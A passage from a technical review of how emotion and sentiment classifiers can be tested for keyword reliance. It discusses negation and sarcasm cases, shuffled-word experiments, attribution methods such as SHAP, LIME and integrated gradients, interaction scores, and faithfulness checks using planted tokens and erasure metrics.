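Much of this gap reflects confusion between pleasant emotions rather than confusion about who feels what. GPT-5.5 chose relief for about half of the people with a pleasant emotion, although relief was correct for only 22% of them, and it recognised only a fifth of the joy cases. A model that answers relief instead of joy has still identified which person is pleased. Four ordinary emotion classifiers scored near chance, but they had been trained to give one emotion per text rather than one per person. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction*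 (2022) describes a classifier better suited to such scenes, which takes a person's position in the text and predicts that person's emotion.

CHIARO has no conflict cases because it contains no emotion words, but one could easily adapt it by naming one person's feeling and asking for the other's. For example, if the text is "a delighted child kicks the seat of the man in front" and the question is what the man feels, a keyword spotter predicts joy.

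Sarcasm provides conflict cases without any editing. *Sarc7* (2025) defines it as remarks that convey the opposite of their literal meaning, and reports that language models generally classify it poorly. The hidden emotions in the study by Lv and colleagues come close to testing emotion labels on sarcasm, though some are hidden by politeness rather than sarcasm.

A classifier that can't interpret sarcasm might at least be less confident in its answer. Shroff found that the RoBERTa sentiment classifier's confidence averaged 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 others. Shroff concludes that the classifier's confidence reflects its uncertainty about irony. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to be of much use. The test statistic implies that a random sarcastic tweet gets lower confidence than a random other tweet about 55% of the time (an AUROC of .55).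 The tweets also have no sentiment labels, so they can't be used to measure how often sarcasm led the classifier to the wrong answer.

### Shuffled words

A cruder way to keep the words and change the meaning is to put them in random order. Pham, Bui and colleagues did this in *Out of Order* (2020), and their experiment did a lot to spread the suspicion that transformers only look at keywords. They fine-tuned BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT on several language tasks, including SST-2, in which a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then took sentences that the models had classified correctly, half of them positive, and shuffled the words.

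On average, 84% of the predictions stayed the same. Random guessing would have kept 50%, so Pham and colleagues put the result on a scale from 0, where order makes no difference, to 1, where shuffling reduces a model to guessing. With p as the percentage of correct predictions after shuffling and b as the percentage expected from guessing, the score is

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b).

For the film reviews, this is 16/50, or 0.32. The models' average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. The result agrees with what Chavan and colleagues found when they shuffled tweets.

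Pham and colleagues then looked for the words behind these predictions. RoBERTa still classified about 65% of the test sentences correctly in five different random word orders. For each of these sentences, they used an attribution method called LIME to find the most important word, then looked it up in a lexicon of positive and negative words. The sentence was positive every time this word was positive, and negative 94% of the time when the word was negative. They conclude that a single word is enough to classify at least 60% of the test sentences correctly.

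This figure is less certain than the first. The lexicon contained only 57% of the important words, so the direct evidence covers about 36% of the test sentences (0.65 × 0.57 × 0.97). The 60% claim seems to assume that the other words would have been just as informative. LIME also selected each word with the help of a model that had read the whole sentence and classified it correctly. Someone choosing one word without that help would sometimes choose the wrong one, such as the obvious "terrific" in "a terrific cast can't save it".

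Both numbers reflect the film reviews at least as much as the models. The same kinds of models fell to 51%, close to chance, when their task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so they can use word order if the task requires it. Before training RoBERTa on each task, Pham and colleagues also trained it to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped. This made it more sensitive to word order on all five tasks and slightly more accurate on four of them, but its average accuracy on film reviews went from 94.5% to 94.2%.

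Readers wouldn't do much better at noticing a change of meaning, because the meaning often doesn't change. One of the shuffled reviews reads "the film thrilling performances are 's", and most people would still call it positive. If the goal is to match readers, the model's unchanged answer is correct. Pham and colleagues mention studies in which people also ignored word order, especially when one interpretation was much more plausible than the others.

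*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) showed how little information word order adds in many texts. Their program starts with a sentence's words in random order, then repeatedly cuts the sequence into pieces and rearranges them. It keeps a new order if the language model GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, and stops when it finds no further improvement. Reordering shuffled test sentences this way recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost from the shuffling, and all of it on some tasks.

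If a program can usually recover a sentence's order from its shuffled words, a transformer might partly do so too. Its answer on a shuffled sentence could then still depend on how the words combine, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it relies on keywords. Shuffling also rarely produces the cases that matter most here, which are proper sentences with a different meaning. Swapping the two emotion words in "My sister is furious and I am delighted" does produce one.

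The results are also old and come from small models with two sentiment labels, so they can't be used to predict how a current language model would label emotions. But they show that a model can do very well on a popular test set even when its predictions depend little on word order.

### Two tests of one shortcut

Conflict cases have their own weakness, which Joshi and colleagues found when they tested whether inference models use the word-overlap shortcut. Such a test needs pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where the second does not follow from the first. Joshi and colleagues took these pairs from HANS, a set that other researchers had built for this purpose, and from the ordinary test data of MNLI.

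| Model, trained on MNLI | Correct on HANS | Correct on the MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large made errors on 44% of the pairs in one set and 6% in the other, so whether it seems to rely on the shortcut heavily or hardly at all depends on which set is used.

The two sets differ in what else they test. Many of the HANS pairs depend on the passive voice or on words like "probably", as in "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't imply that they did. Such sentences are rare in MNLI, so a model may fail on them because it never learned the construction. This problem is hard to avoid, since if the suspicious feature stays and the correct label changes, something else in the text must have changed, and the model has to interpret that correctly too.

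Likewise, an emotion model that labels the sarcastic sentence about Fridays as anger may rely on "furious", or it may lack the information that people like having Fridays off. A low score on sarcasm would be consistent with a high score on negation.

One remedy is to test negation without an emotion word. "He read my diary out to the whole class" suggests anger, and "He did not read my diary out to the whole class" doesn't. If a classifier labels both as anger, it has trouble with negation in general, and its failure on "not furious" is weak evidence of keyword reliance. If it gets this pair right but still labels "not furious" as anger, the emotion word is probably causing the error.

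Edits can also have side effects, which a control edit can measure. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) re-examined an earlier test in which a model reads that someone likes or doesn't like an activity and then completes a sentence about that person. Intensifiers such as "really" in some of the sentences strongly affected the results for BERT and RoBERTa. For "I am not furious about the new schedule", a suitable control is "I am now furious about the new schedule", which is just as long but still expresses anger. Only the edit with "not" should change the model's answer.

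Researchers can collect conflict cases from existing text instead of constructing them. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) trained three neural models and a bag-of-words model on six datasets, collected the sentences that all four got wrong, and annotated them for 18 phenomena, including negation and sarcasm. These sentences are more natural than edited ones. But because they were chosen for making all four models fail, they can't show how often such failures occur, and some may have the wrong label.

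The specific wrong answers a model gives are also informative. A model that relies on keywords should return the keyword's emotion, so keyword reliance would not explain an answer of surprise to the sentence about Fridays. Suppose a model misclassifies 40 of 100 negated texts and 60 of 100 sarcastic ones, and returns the keyword's emotion in 38 of the 40 negation errors but only 15 of the 60 sarcasm errors. Keyword reliance could then explain nearly all of the negation errors, but at most a quarter of the sarcasm errors.

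## What do attribution scores show about emotion classifiers?

The experiments so far compare a classifier's labels for different texts. An attribution method instead takes a single prediction and gives each word in the text a score, which is positive if the word counted towards the label and negative if it counted against it. Even if "furious" gets nearly all of the score, the classifier doesn't necessarily rely on keywords.

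Two toy classifiers show why this doesn't follow. Model A outputs 1, for anger, whenever a text contains "furious", and 0 otherwise. Model B does the same, except that it outputs 0 if the text also contains "not". Both output 1 for "I am furious about this", but only Model A outputs 1 for "I am not furious".

### Removing one word or many

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes a word and measures how far the output falls. If f(x) is the output for the whole text, the score of word i is

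LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i).

For the sentence "I am furious about this", removing "furious" changes both models' output from 1 to 0, and removing any other word leaves it at 1. So "furious" scores 1 and the other words score 0 in both models.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this to three neural networks that rated sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. The highest-scoring words were nearly all strong judgements, such as "masterpiece", "dreadful" and "pathetic". The most accurate network, which got 52.6% of the sentences right, was also the most affected by removing such words. "Wonderful" scored 9.5 on average for this network and 0.7 for the least accurate one, which got 45.3% right. The scores are relative to each network's initial uncertainty about the right label, so greater confidence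 may explain some of the difference. Still, the most accurate network's greater dependence on sentiment words suggests that such dependence is not always a fault.

Words with negative scores are more useful for finding faults. Li and colleagues scored each word by its effect on the correct label, so a negative score means the network did better without the word. Two examples are "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this" and "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Both sentences are conflict cases that occurred naturally in reviews. Sorting a labelled corpus by negative scores is therefore an easy way to find such cases.

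Like any test of one word at a time, leave-one-out misses keyword reliance when a text contains both "furious" and "livid". If a classifier detects anger by spotting either word, removing one doesn't change its output, so each word scores 0.

Shapley values avoid this by removing words in every possible combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and noting how much each one changes the output. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders, or

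φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where n is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of the other words, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. "Furious" and "livid" each come first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) show in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores add up to the model's output minus its output for an empty text, a missing word gets a score of zero, and a word's score never falls when a change to the model makes the word contribute more. Calculating these values exactly for a 20-word tweet would require running the model on over a million versions of the text, so their method, SHAP, estimates them from a sample of those versions.

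The two toy models get different scores on "I am not furious". For model A, "furious" has a Shapley value of 1 and "not" has 0. For model B, each word's effect depends on which is added first. If "furious" is added first, it raises the output to 1 and "not" then brings it back to 0. If "not" is added first, neither word changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 for "furious" and −0.5 for "not". Leave-one-out gives 0 and −1 instead, because removing "furious" leaves model B's output at 0, while removing "not" raises it to 1.

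### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, the method Pham and colleagues used on their shuffled reviews, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many versions of the text by deleting random words.
2. Record the classifier's output f(z) for each version z.
3. Give each version a weight of exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weights fall.
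4. Choose a limited number of words, K, and find the score for each that makes the sum of the scores of the words present in z match f(z) as closely as possible, counting the errors by weight.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this procedure returns Shapley values with one particular choice of weights, but other weights can give different scores. If only "not" and "furious" vary, LIME gives "furious" a score between 0 and 0.5 for model B, depending on how steeply the weights fall.

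LIME is very good at exposing a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The word has nothing to do with atheism, so its high score is enough to show that the classifier is faulty. A high score for "furious" would not be enough to show a fault in an emotion classifier, because human readers also use that word to recognize anger.

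Integrated gradients works inside the network. A neural classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, and its gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one of those numbers changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral input x′, such as all zeros, move in a straight line to the real input x, and add up the gradients along the way:

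IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers that represent it, and the scores for all the words add up to F(x) − F(x′). The method usually needs only 20 to 300 steps, but it requires the network's gradients, which companies that sell access to a language model don't normally provide.

The scores depend partly on inputs that aren't words. Suppose a and b go from 0 to 1 as "furious" and "not" fade in. A network that computes a(1 − b) and one that computes a(1 − b)² both agree with model B on every real text. But for "I am not furious", integrated gradients gives "furious" and "not" scores of 0.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 0.33 and −0.33 in the second.

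Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where integrated gradients disagrees with Shapley values. If the output is the smaller of two inputs with values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. They admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples, and they offer four new sets of conditions.

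### How concentrated are the scores?

To say that a classifier bases its answer on a few words, one needs a number for "a few". Two simple measures start by turning the scores into shares,

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|.

The first is the total share of the k words with the largest shares. The second is the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 if one word has everything and log₂ n if all n words have the same share. The number 2 to the power of H is easier to read, because it says how many equally important words would give the same entropy.

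For example, if "furious" has 73% of the score in a ten-word text and the other nine words have 3% each, the top-1 share is 73%. The entropy is 1.7 bits, the same as if about 3.2 words shared the score equally.

A third measure is the smallest number of words that must be removed to change the label, which can be found without attribution scores. Li and colleagues trained a separate program to search for this smallest set of words.

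These numbers are only comparable if they come from the same method and from texts of similar length. With LIME, much of the result depends on K, the maximum number of words included in the explanation. If K is 6, the top six words hold 100% of the score in any text. Longer texts also tend to have higher entropy because the score is spread over more words.

The larger problem is that on "I am furious about this", "furious" gets the entire attribution score for both toy models. The top-1 share is 100%, the entropy is 0, and removing that word changes the label. A sensible reader would also judge the emotion from that word alone.

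Concentration can even rank models in the wrong order. If an angry text contains "furious", "livid" and "outraged", a word spotter that recognizes all three gives each a third of the score, with an entropy of 1.6 bits. By this measure it looks less dependent on keywords than model B does on the shorter sentence, although model B at least responds to "not".

### Interaction scores

If a classifier handles negation, the effect of "furious" should change when "not" is present. An interaction score measures this change directly. For two words i and j and a set T of other words, it is

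δᵢⱼ(T) = f(T ∪ {i, j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T).

A score of zero means each word has the same effect with or without the other. For "I am not furious", the score is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for model A and 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 for model B.

The Shapley values for this sentence already separate model A from model B, but interactions are needed because of a third kind of classifier. Model C adds 1 for "furious" and subtracts 1 for "not", wherever they occur. It is a bag-of-words model that, like the one in the first section, has learned to treat "not" as evidence against anger.

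| Model | Output for "I am not furious" | Score of "furious" | Score of "not" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Models B and C give this sentence the same output, and in both, each of the two words has half of the total score. Only the interaction shows that "not" cancels "furious" in model B but in model C lowers the score of any text, including "I am not at home".

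The tester has to use the classifier's raw scores for this. If model C reports only "anger" for scores above 0.5 and "no anger" otherwise, its labels match model B's for every text, and the interaction becomes −1. Converting scores to probabilities can also change the interaction. Suppose a bag-of-words model starts from a raw score of −3, adds 6 for "furious" and subtracts 6 for "not", then converts the total into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve. The probabilities have an interaction of −0.86, even though the raw scores have none.

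An interaction of −1 doesn't prove composition either. A word spotter that detects both "furious" and "livid" has an interaction of −1 between them, because the second word adds nothing once the first is there. Model B ignores word order, so it also detects no anger in "I'm not joking, I am furious". A classifier that follows the grammar should show a strong negative interaction between "not" and "furious" in "I am not furious" and little or none in the sentence about joking.

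In real texts, the interaction of a pair can depend on which other words are present. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, average the interaction over random orders of the words, as with Shapley values. In each order, they calculate it using only the words that come before both members of the pair. A single word's score is then its effect on an empty text, and the scores of the words and pairs add up to the whole change in output. For model B, "furious" gets 1, "not" gets 0 and the pair gets −1, which describes the model clearly.

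An older version, the Shapley interaction index, doesn't add up in this way. If a classifier returns anger when a text contains at least two of three angry words, the older index gives every pair an interaction of 0, while the newer one gives each pair 1/3. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several such indices and the conditions each one meets. Researchers should therefore name the index they used.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that if a network shows no interaction between a negation and the sentiment word it modifies, "then the network needs fixing". They tested a small sentiment network on a hundred sentences from film reviews, using their index of interactions between words. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between "won't" and "disappointed" made up 0.778 of the total change in output, so the network had learned something about negation.

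In a review that began "A crisp psychological drama", however, "crisp" had an interaction of 0.48 with "A". According to the paper, this is because the network gives "crisp" more weight at the beginning of a review. That pattern reflects a habit of reviewers rather than a rule of English, so a large interaction can itself be a shortcut. The paper also shows only the examples its authors found interesting, so readers can't tell how often the network handled negation.

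Calculating every interaction in a long text is slow, so Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to pick out a few influential words and looked only at pairs of those. This method could miss a "not" whose own score is low. But a tester who already knows which pair matters can calculate its interaction from only four versions of the text. This takes little compute even for a large language model, as long as the model returns probabilities that the tester can convert back into raw scores.

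### Scores for whole phrases

A related approach scores phrases as well as words. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update an internal state. For a chosen phrase, the method splits the final state h into two parts,

h = β + γ,

where β comes from the phrase alone and γ from everything that involves other words. As it reads, an LSTM multiplies quantities that depend on the current word by quantities that depend on the earlier ones. The method approximates each of these quantities as a sum of contributions and multiplies out the sums. Products that involve only the phrase go into β and the rest into γ. The phrase's score is what the output layer makes of β.

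The main example is "used to be my favorite", from a negative review. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and two other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The equivalent for an emotion classifier would be "I used to be furious".

The other methods measure something different from contextual decomposition, though Murdoch and colleagues treat their results as failures. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "favorite" in this particular sentence. The word may well add nothing to a positive rating there, just as "furious" scores 0 for model B in "I am not furious". Contextual decomposition estimates what the phrase would contribute by itself. To find out whether a classifier combines two phrases, one needs an estimate of this kind for each phrase and for the whole.

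For negated phrases, they therefore took the score of the whole phrase and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the part it negates. The results clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", while leave-one-out results for the two groups overlapped. The LSTM had evidently learned to do more with "not" than count it as a negative word. Some of this may be memorization, since the phrases came from the training data. The LSTM's accuracy was 87.2%, against 83.2% for a bag-of-words model, so whatever it had learned about combining words did not raise its accuracy much.

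Attribution scores split a prediction among the input words only approximately. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that words' effects on one another can't be divided exactly into separate contributions, and uses the remainder to measure how strongly words depend on each other.

Contextual decomposition was designed around the LSTM's structure, but most classifiers today are transformers. HEDGE works for transformers, and *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to BERT. HEDGE splits a text where the interaction between the parts is weakest, then splits the parts in the same way. To score a part, it replaces all the other words with padding and measures how decisively the model still predicts the label. If a classifier treats "not furious" as a unit, HEDGE should separate the two words late, so an early split means the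 classifier probably handles them independently.

### Do the scores fall on the event?

Researchers have also compared attribution scores with the words that describe the stimulus. For *Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion*, Singh, Caragea and Li (2023) built a dataset called EmoTrigger to do this ("triggers" is their word for stimuli). It contains 900 short texts: 580 from GoEmotions, 160 from tweets about hurricanes and 160 from a forum for cancer survivors. Three linguistics students saw each text with its emotion label and marked the words that described the emotion's cause. Their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

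The main classifier was EmoBERTa, a fine-tuned relative of BERT. Singh and colleagues calculated its SHAP scores and compared the high-scoring words with the marked stimuli. They also compared the scores with the NRC lexicon and with keyphrases, the main topical phrases that a separate program picked out of a text.

| | Hurricane tweets | Cancer forum | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBERTa's macro F1 for emotions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
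| Overlap with stimuli (F1): SHAP words | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Overlap with stimuli (F1): keyphrases | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Overlap with stimuli (F1): lexicon words | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of SHAP scores with lexicon words | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of SHAP scores with keyphrases | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that such models pick up topical cues rather than the causes of emotions, and that they rely on explicit emotion words less than expected. The first conclusion fits the topic bias that Wegge and Klinger found. But there are several reasons to be careful with these figures.

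The low overlap with the stimuli is weak evidence of a fault, because the students marked what caused the emotion, not what reveals it. Someone who recognises the anger in "I am furious that he read my diary out to the whole class" from the word "furious" would still mark the diary as the cause. A classifier that used every word exactly as readers do could therefore have a low overlap too. The students' marks also mix words that describe the cause with words that reveal the emotion. One example in their instructions includes "very scary" in the cause of fear. Ju and colleagues point out that a low overlap doesn't mean the SHAP scores are wrong either, since a model needn't reach its answer the way people do.

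EmoBERTa was also a poor classifier, with a macro F1 between 0.34 and 0.48. It must have got many of the texts wrong, and the attribution scores for a wrong prediction show which words led to the error. Singh and colleagues don't report the overlap separately for correct predictions, and a better classifier might rely on different words.

The high correlation between SHAP scores and keyphrases may mean little, because keyphrases can cover most of the meaningful words in a short post. One post asks whether an "old, ugly, fat, stupid" person should be eating "unhealthy meals". The keyphrases make up six of its 17 words and include all the insults. They correlate with the SHAP scores partly because both leave out words like "an" and "should".

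An invented example helps to interpret the two correlations. In it, a 17-word post has six words in keyphrases, and one of those words is also in the lexicon.

| How the classifier divides its score | Correlation with lexicon word | Correlation with keyphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among the six keyphrase words | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 60% to the lexicon word, 8% to each of the other five | 0.97 | 0.57 |

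The real figures for the hurricane tweets, 0.38 and 0.96, look much more like the first row, so EmoBERTa probably didn't base its predictions on a single lexicon word per tweet. It may still have relied on emotion words that the lexicon lacks, and a classifier that adds up six informative words regardless of how they fit together is still a bag-of-words model.

Singh and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca, all of which are now old. GPT-4 reached a macro F1 above 0.9 for emotions, and the words it named as important overlapped with the stimuli at 0.65 to 0.68. The prompt asked the models to name the words that mattered most for detecting the emotion, so these results are not attribution scores, and a model may not have used the words it named. The prompt also showed the models what sort of answer to give, with examples that listed "scary" as the important word for fear, and "tears"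 and "hard" for sadness.

A second prompt supplied the emotion and asked GPT-4 for the stimulus instead. The overlap rose only slightly, to between 0.68 and 0.71. Apparently, either GPT-4 returned much the same words when asked for evidence as when asked for causes, or the texts were too short to show a difference.

*Can Emotion Carriers Explain Automatic Sentiment Prediction?* (Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2022), a similar study, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about emotion words. It used 481 personal stories by Italian speakers receiving cognitive behavioural therapy. Annotators rated the sentiment of each short segment and marked the people, things and events that conveyed the writer's feelings. The researchers fine-tuned an Italian version of BERT to predict the sentiment and applied integrated gradients to the segments it predicted correctly. Limiting the analysis to correct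 predictions avoids one of the weaknesses of EmoTrigger.

To find the influential words, Mousavi and colleagues masked the words of each segment, starting with the highest-scoring, until the predicted sentiment changed. Only 39.5% of the influential words were in the parts annotators had marked. They conclude that the model relies mostly on words such as "happy" and "frustrated", while people look at events.

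Some of this contrast comes from the instructions. The annotators had to choose from a list of phrases that left out explicit emotion words, so they couldn't have marked "happy". The word "mostly" is also doubtful. According to an Italian sentiment lexicon, about 40% of the influential nouns, verbs and adjectives were positive or negative, and the rest were neutral. The lexicon may have missed some emotion words, but these figures suggest that the model also used many other words.

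The masking results support the conclusion better. Masking the emotion words lowered the model's confidence in its prediction by 0.36, while masking the highest-scoring phrase that the annotators had marked lowered it by 0.15. Masking just the highest-scoring word of any kind lowered it by 0.55. Emotion words therefore mattered more to this model than the events did. Mousavi and colleagues didn't measure how far readers' confidence would fall on the same masked segments, so the results don't show whether emotion words mattered too much.

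## How far can attribution scores be trusted?

Attribution methods can disagree widely about a single prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four of them to a film review that BERT had classified. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

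An attribution score is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which words a neural network used.

### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues got around this by training models to depend on words they had chosen themselves. They took sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Into some of these texts they inserted made-up tokens, #0 and #1, and then set the label by one of three rules:

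1. Single word: #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
2. Word in context: the tokens have these meanings only if a third made-up token is also in the text.
3. Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The planted texts made each training set 20% larger. Models trained on the combined data classified at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly, while models trained only on the original data got 50% right. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the first group's answers, so a faithful attribution method should rank those tokens at the top.

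The table shows the share of planted tokens among each method's top-ranked words on the film review sentences. This share is based on the top word for the first rule and the top two words for the others.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | .95 | .50 | .51 |
| Gradient, mean | .41 | .44 | .42 | .28 | .23 | .28 |
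| Gradient times input | .29 | .58 | .31 | 1.00 | .76 | .92 |
| Integrated gradients | .71 | .58 | .71 | 1.00 | .87 | .71 |
| LIME | .98 | .88 | .77 | 1.00 | .84 | .85 |

The first two rows use the same gradient, which is a list of numbers for each word that the method has to reduce to a single number. For BERT, taking the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares) scored .87 or more on all three datasets. Taking the mean never scored above .46, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own vector found the single planted word every time in the LSTM, but only 29% of the time in BERT.

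Other settings also affected the scores. The table's integrated gradients scores use BERT's mask token as the neutral input (the unknown-word token for the LSTM). With all zeros, the more usual choice, the score for a single word in BERT fell from .71 to .29. Using ten times as many steps hardly helped. LIME improved with more altered versions of the text, especially on the toxic comments, where its score for a single word in BERT rose from .67 with 100 versions to .98 with 1,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

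The test is most useful for ruling methods out. If a method misses a word that completely determines the label, its low score for "furious" is no evidence that the model ignores that word. The Italian therapy study by Mousavi and colleagues used integrated gradients on a BERT model, so its finding that many influential words were neutral may depend partly on the settings. EmoTrigger used SHAP, which Bastings and colleagues didn't test.

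Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a planted token is much simpler than an emotion word. It has no synonyms and no meaning outside the rule, and the rest of the text adds no further evidence for the label. In "I am furious that he read my diary out to the whole class", the model may use both the emotion word and the event, and nobody knows how a faithful method should divide the credit between them. The test also checks only the ranking of the words. The top-1 share and the entropy depend on the size of the scores, which could be wrong even if the ranking is right.

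Even a perfect attribution method can identify the tokens that matter without showing how their order matters. Under the ordered-pair rule, reversing the two tokens reverses the label, but a perfect method ranks the same two tokens highest either way. Similarly, "furious" and "delighted" could rank highest in the sentence about the two sisters whether or not the model matches each emotion to the right sister. Gradient length, the best method for BERT, also has no sign, so it can't show whether "not" counts for or against anger.

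Real words can be planted as well. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and tested a large language model. A new method based on the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, separated these names from other words better than existing methods. For emotions, one could plant an invented word that means anger unless a second invented word comes before it, which would at least resemble negation.

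### Deleting the top words

For a real emotion word there is no known right answer, so researchers usually delete the words with the highest scores and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations, define two such checks. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted label for the text x, and r is the set of top words, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

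erasure sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

DeYoung and colleagues call erasure sufficiency "sufficiency". A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top-ranked words weakens the prediction, and low erasure sufficiency, because keeping only those words preserves it. DeYoung and colleagues average each score over five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that it doesn't depend on a single one. In a 20-word tweet, 1% is a fifth of a word, so cut-offs based on a number of words would make more sense for short texts.

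On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of .187 and an erasure sufficiency of .093, compared with .058 and .330 for random scores. Attention weights, which show how strongly the model connects words, had a lower comprehensiveness of .129 but agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked as reasons for the label. A heat map that highlights "furious" will look right to most readers whether or not the model used the word.

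Erasure sufficiency differs from the causal sufficiency defined earlier, which is the probability that adding a word to a text that lacks it produces the label. Their scales run in opposite directions, so an erasure sufficiency of 0 is very good, while a causal sufficiency of 0 means that adding the word never produces the label.

Model B from the previous section, which returns anger for "furious" unless the text also contains "not", shows how erasure sufficiency differs from causal sufficiency. On "I am furious about this", keeping only "furious" leaves the output at 1, so the erasure sufficiency is 0. If a tester adds "furious" to 100 texts that aren't angry, 30 of which contain "not", model B changes its label on 70 of them, so its causal sufficiency is 0.70. Model A ignores "not", so its causal sufficiency is 1. But on the original sentence both models have a comprehensiveness of 1 and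 an erasure sufficiency of 0, so both heat maps are perfectly faithful yet don't show whether the model handles negation.

A good erasure sufficiency score doesn't single out one explanation either, because several different sets of words may each be enough to preserve a prediction. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the best one. This method beat LIME on erasure sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Finding that "furious" is enough to preserve a prediction therefore doesn't rule out that the event would be enough too.

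### The problem with deleted text

Deleting words can produce text unlike the training data. If the probability of anger falls when "furious" is deleted from "I am furious about this", the model may have relied on that word, or it may be responding to the ungrammatical sentence that remains, "I am about this".

Hase and colleagues think the usual statement of this problem isn't quite right, because for a given trained model only the words changed, so there is no doubt about what caused the drop. They object instead that the size of the drop depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect. In their example, a developer trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary, one word at a time, and then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. That token never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance details such as the random starting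 weights.

An emotion classifier might give "furious" a 95% probability of anger. If one training run happens to give the mask token a 10% probability of anger and another gives it 90%, the comprehensiveness of "furious" is 0.85 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, though both models learned the same thing about the word.

One remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. LIME's comprehensiveness fell by 7 to 16 points on the five datasets in the main results. The original scores probably came partly from the strangeness of texts with missing words, although the retrained models may also rely on different words.

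Only people who can retrain the classifier can use this remedy, and it could affect the behaviour they want to measure. If "not" is removed from "I am not furious any more" and the label stays neutral, the model learns from a wrong example. Training on fragments could also teach it to guess from whichever words remain. A related method, ROAR, retrains a model each time more words are removed. The new model can then learn to use clues that the original ignored, as with the masked tweets in the Implicit Emotion Shared Task.

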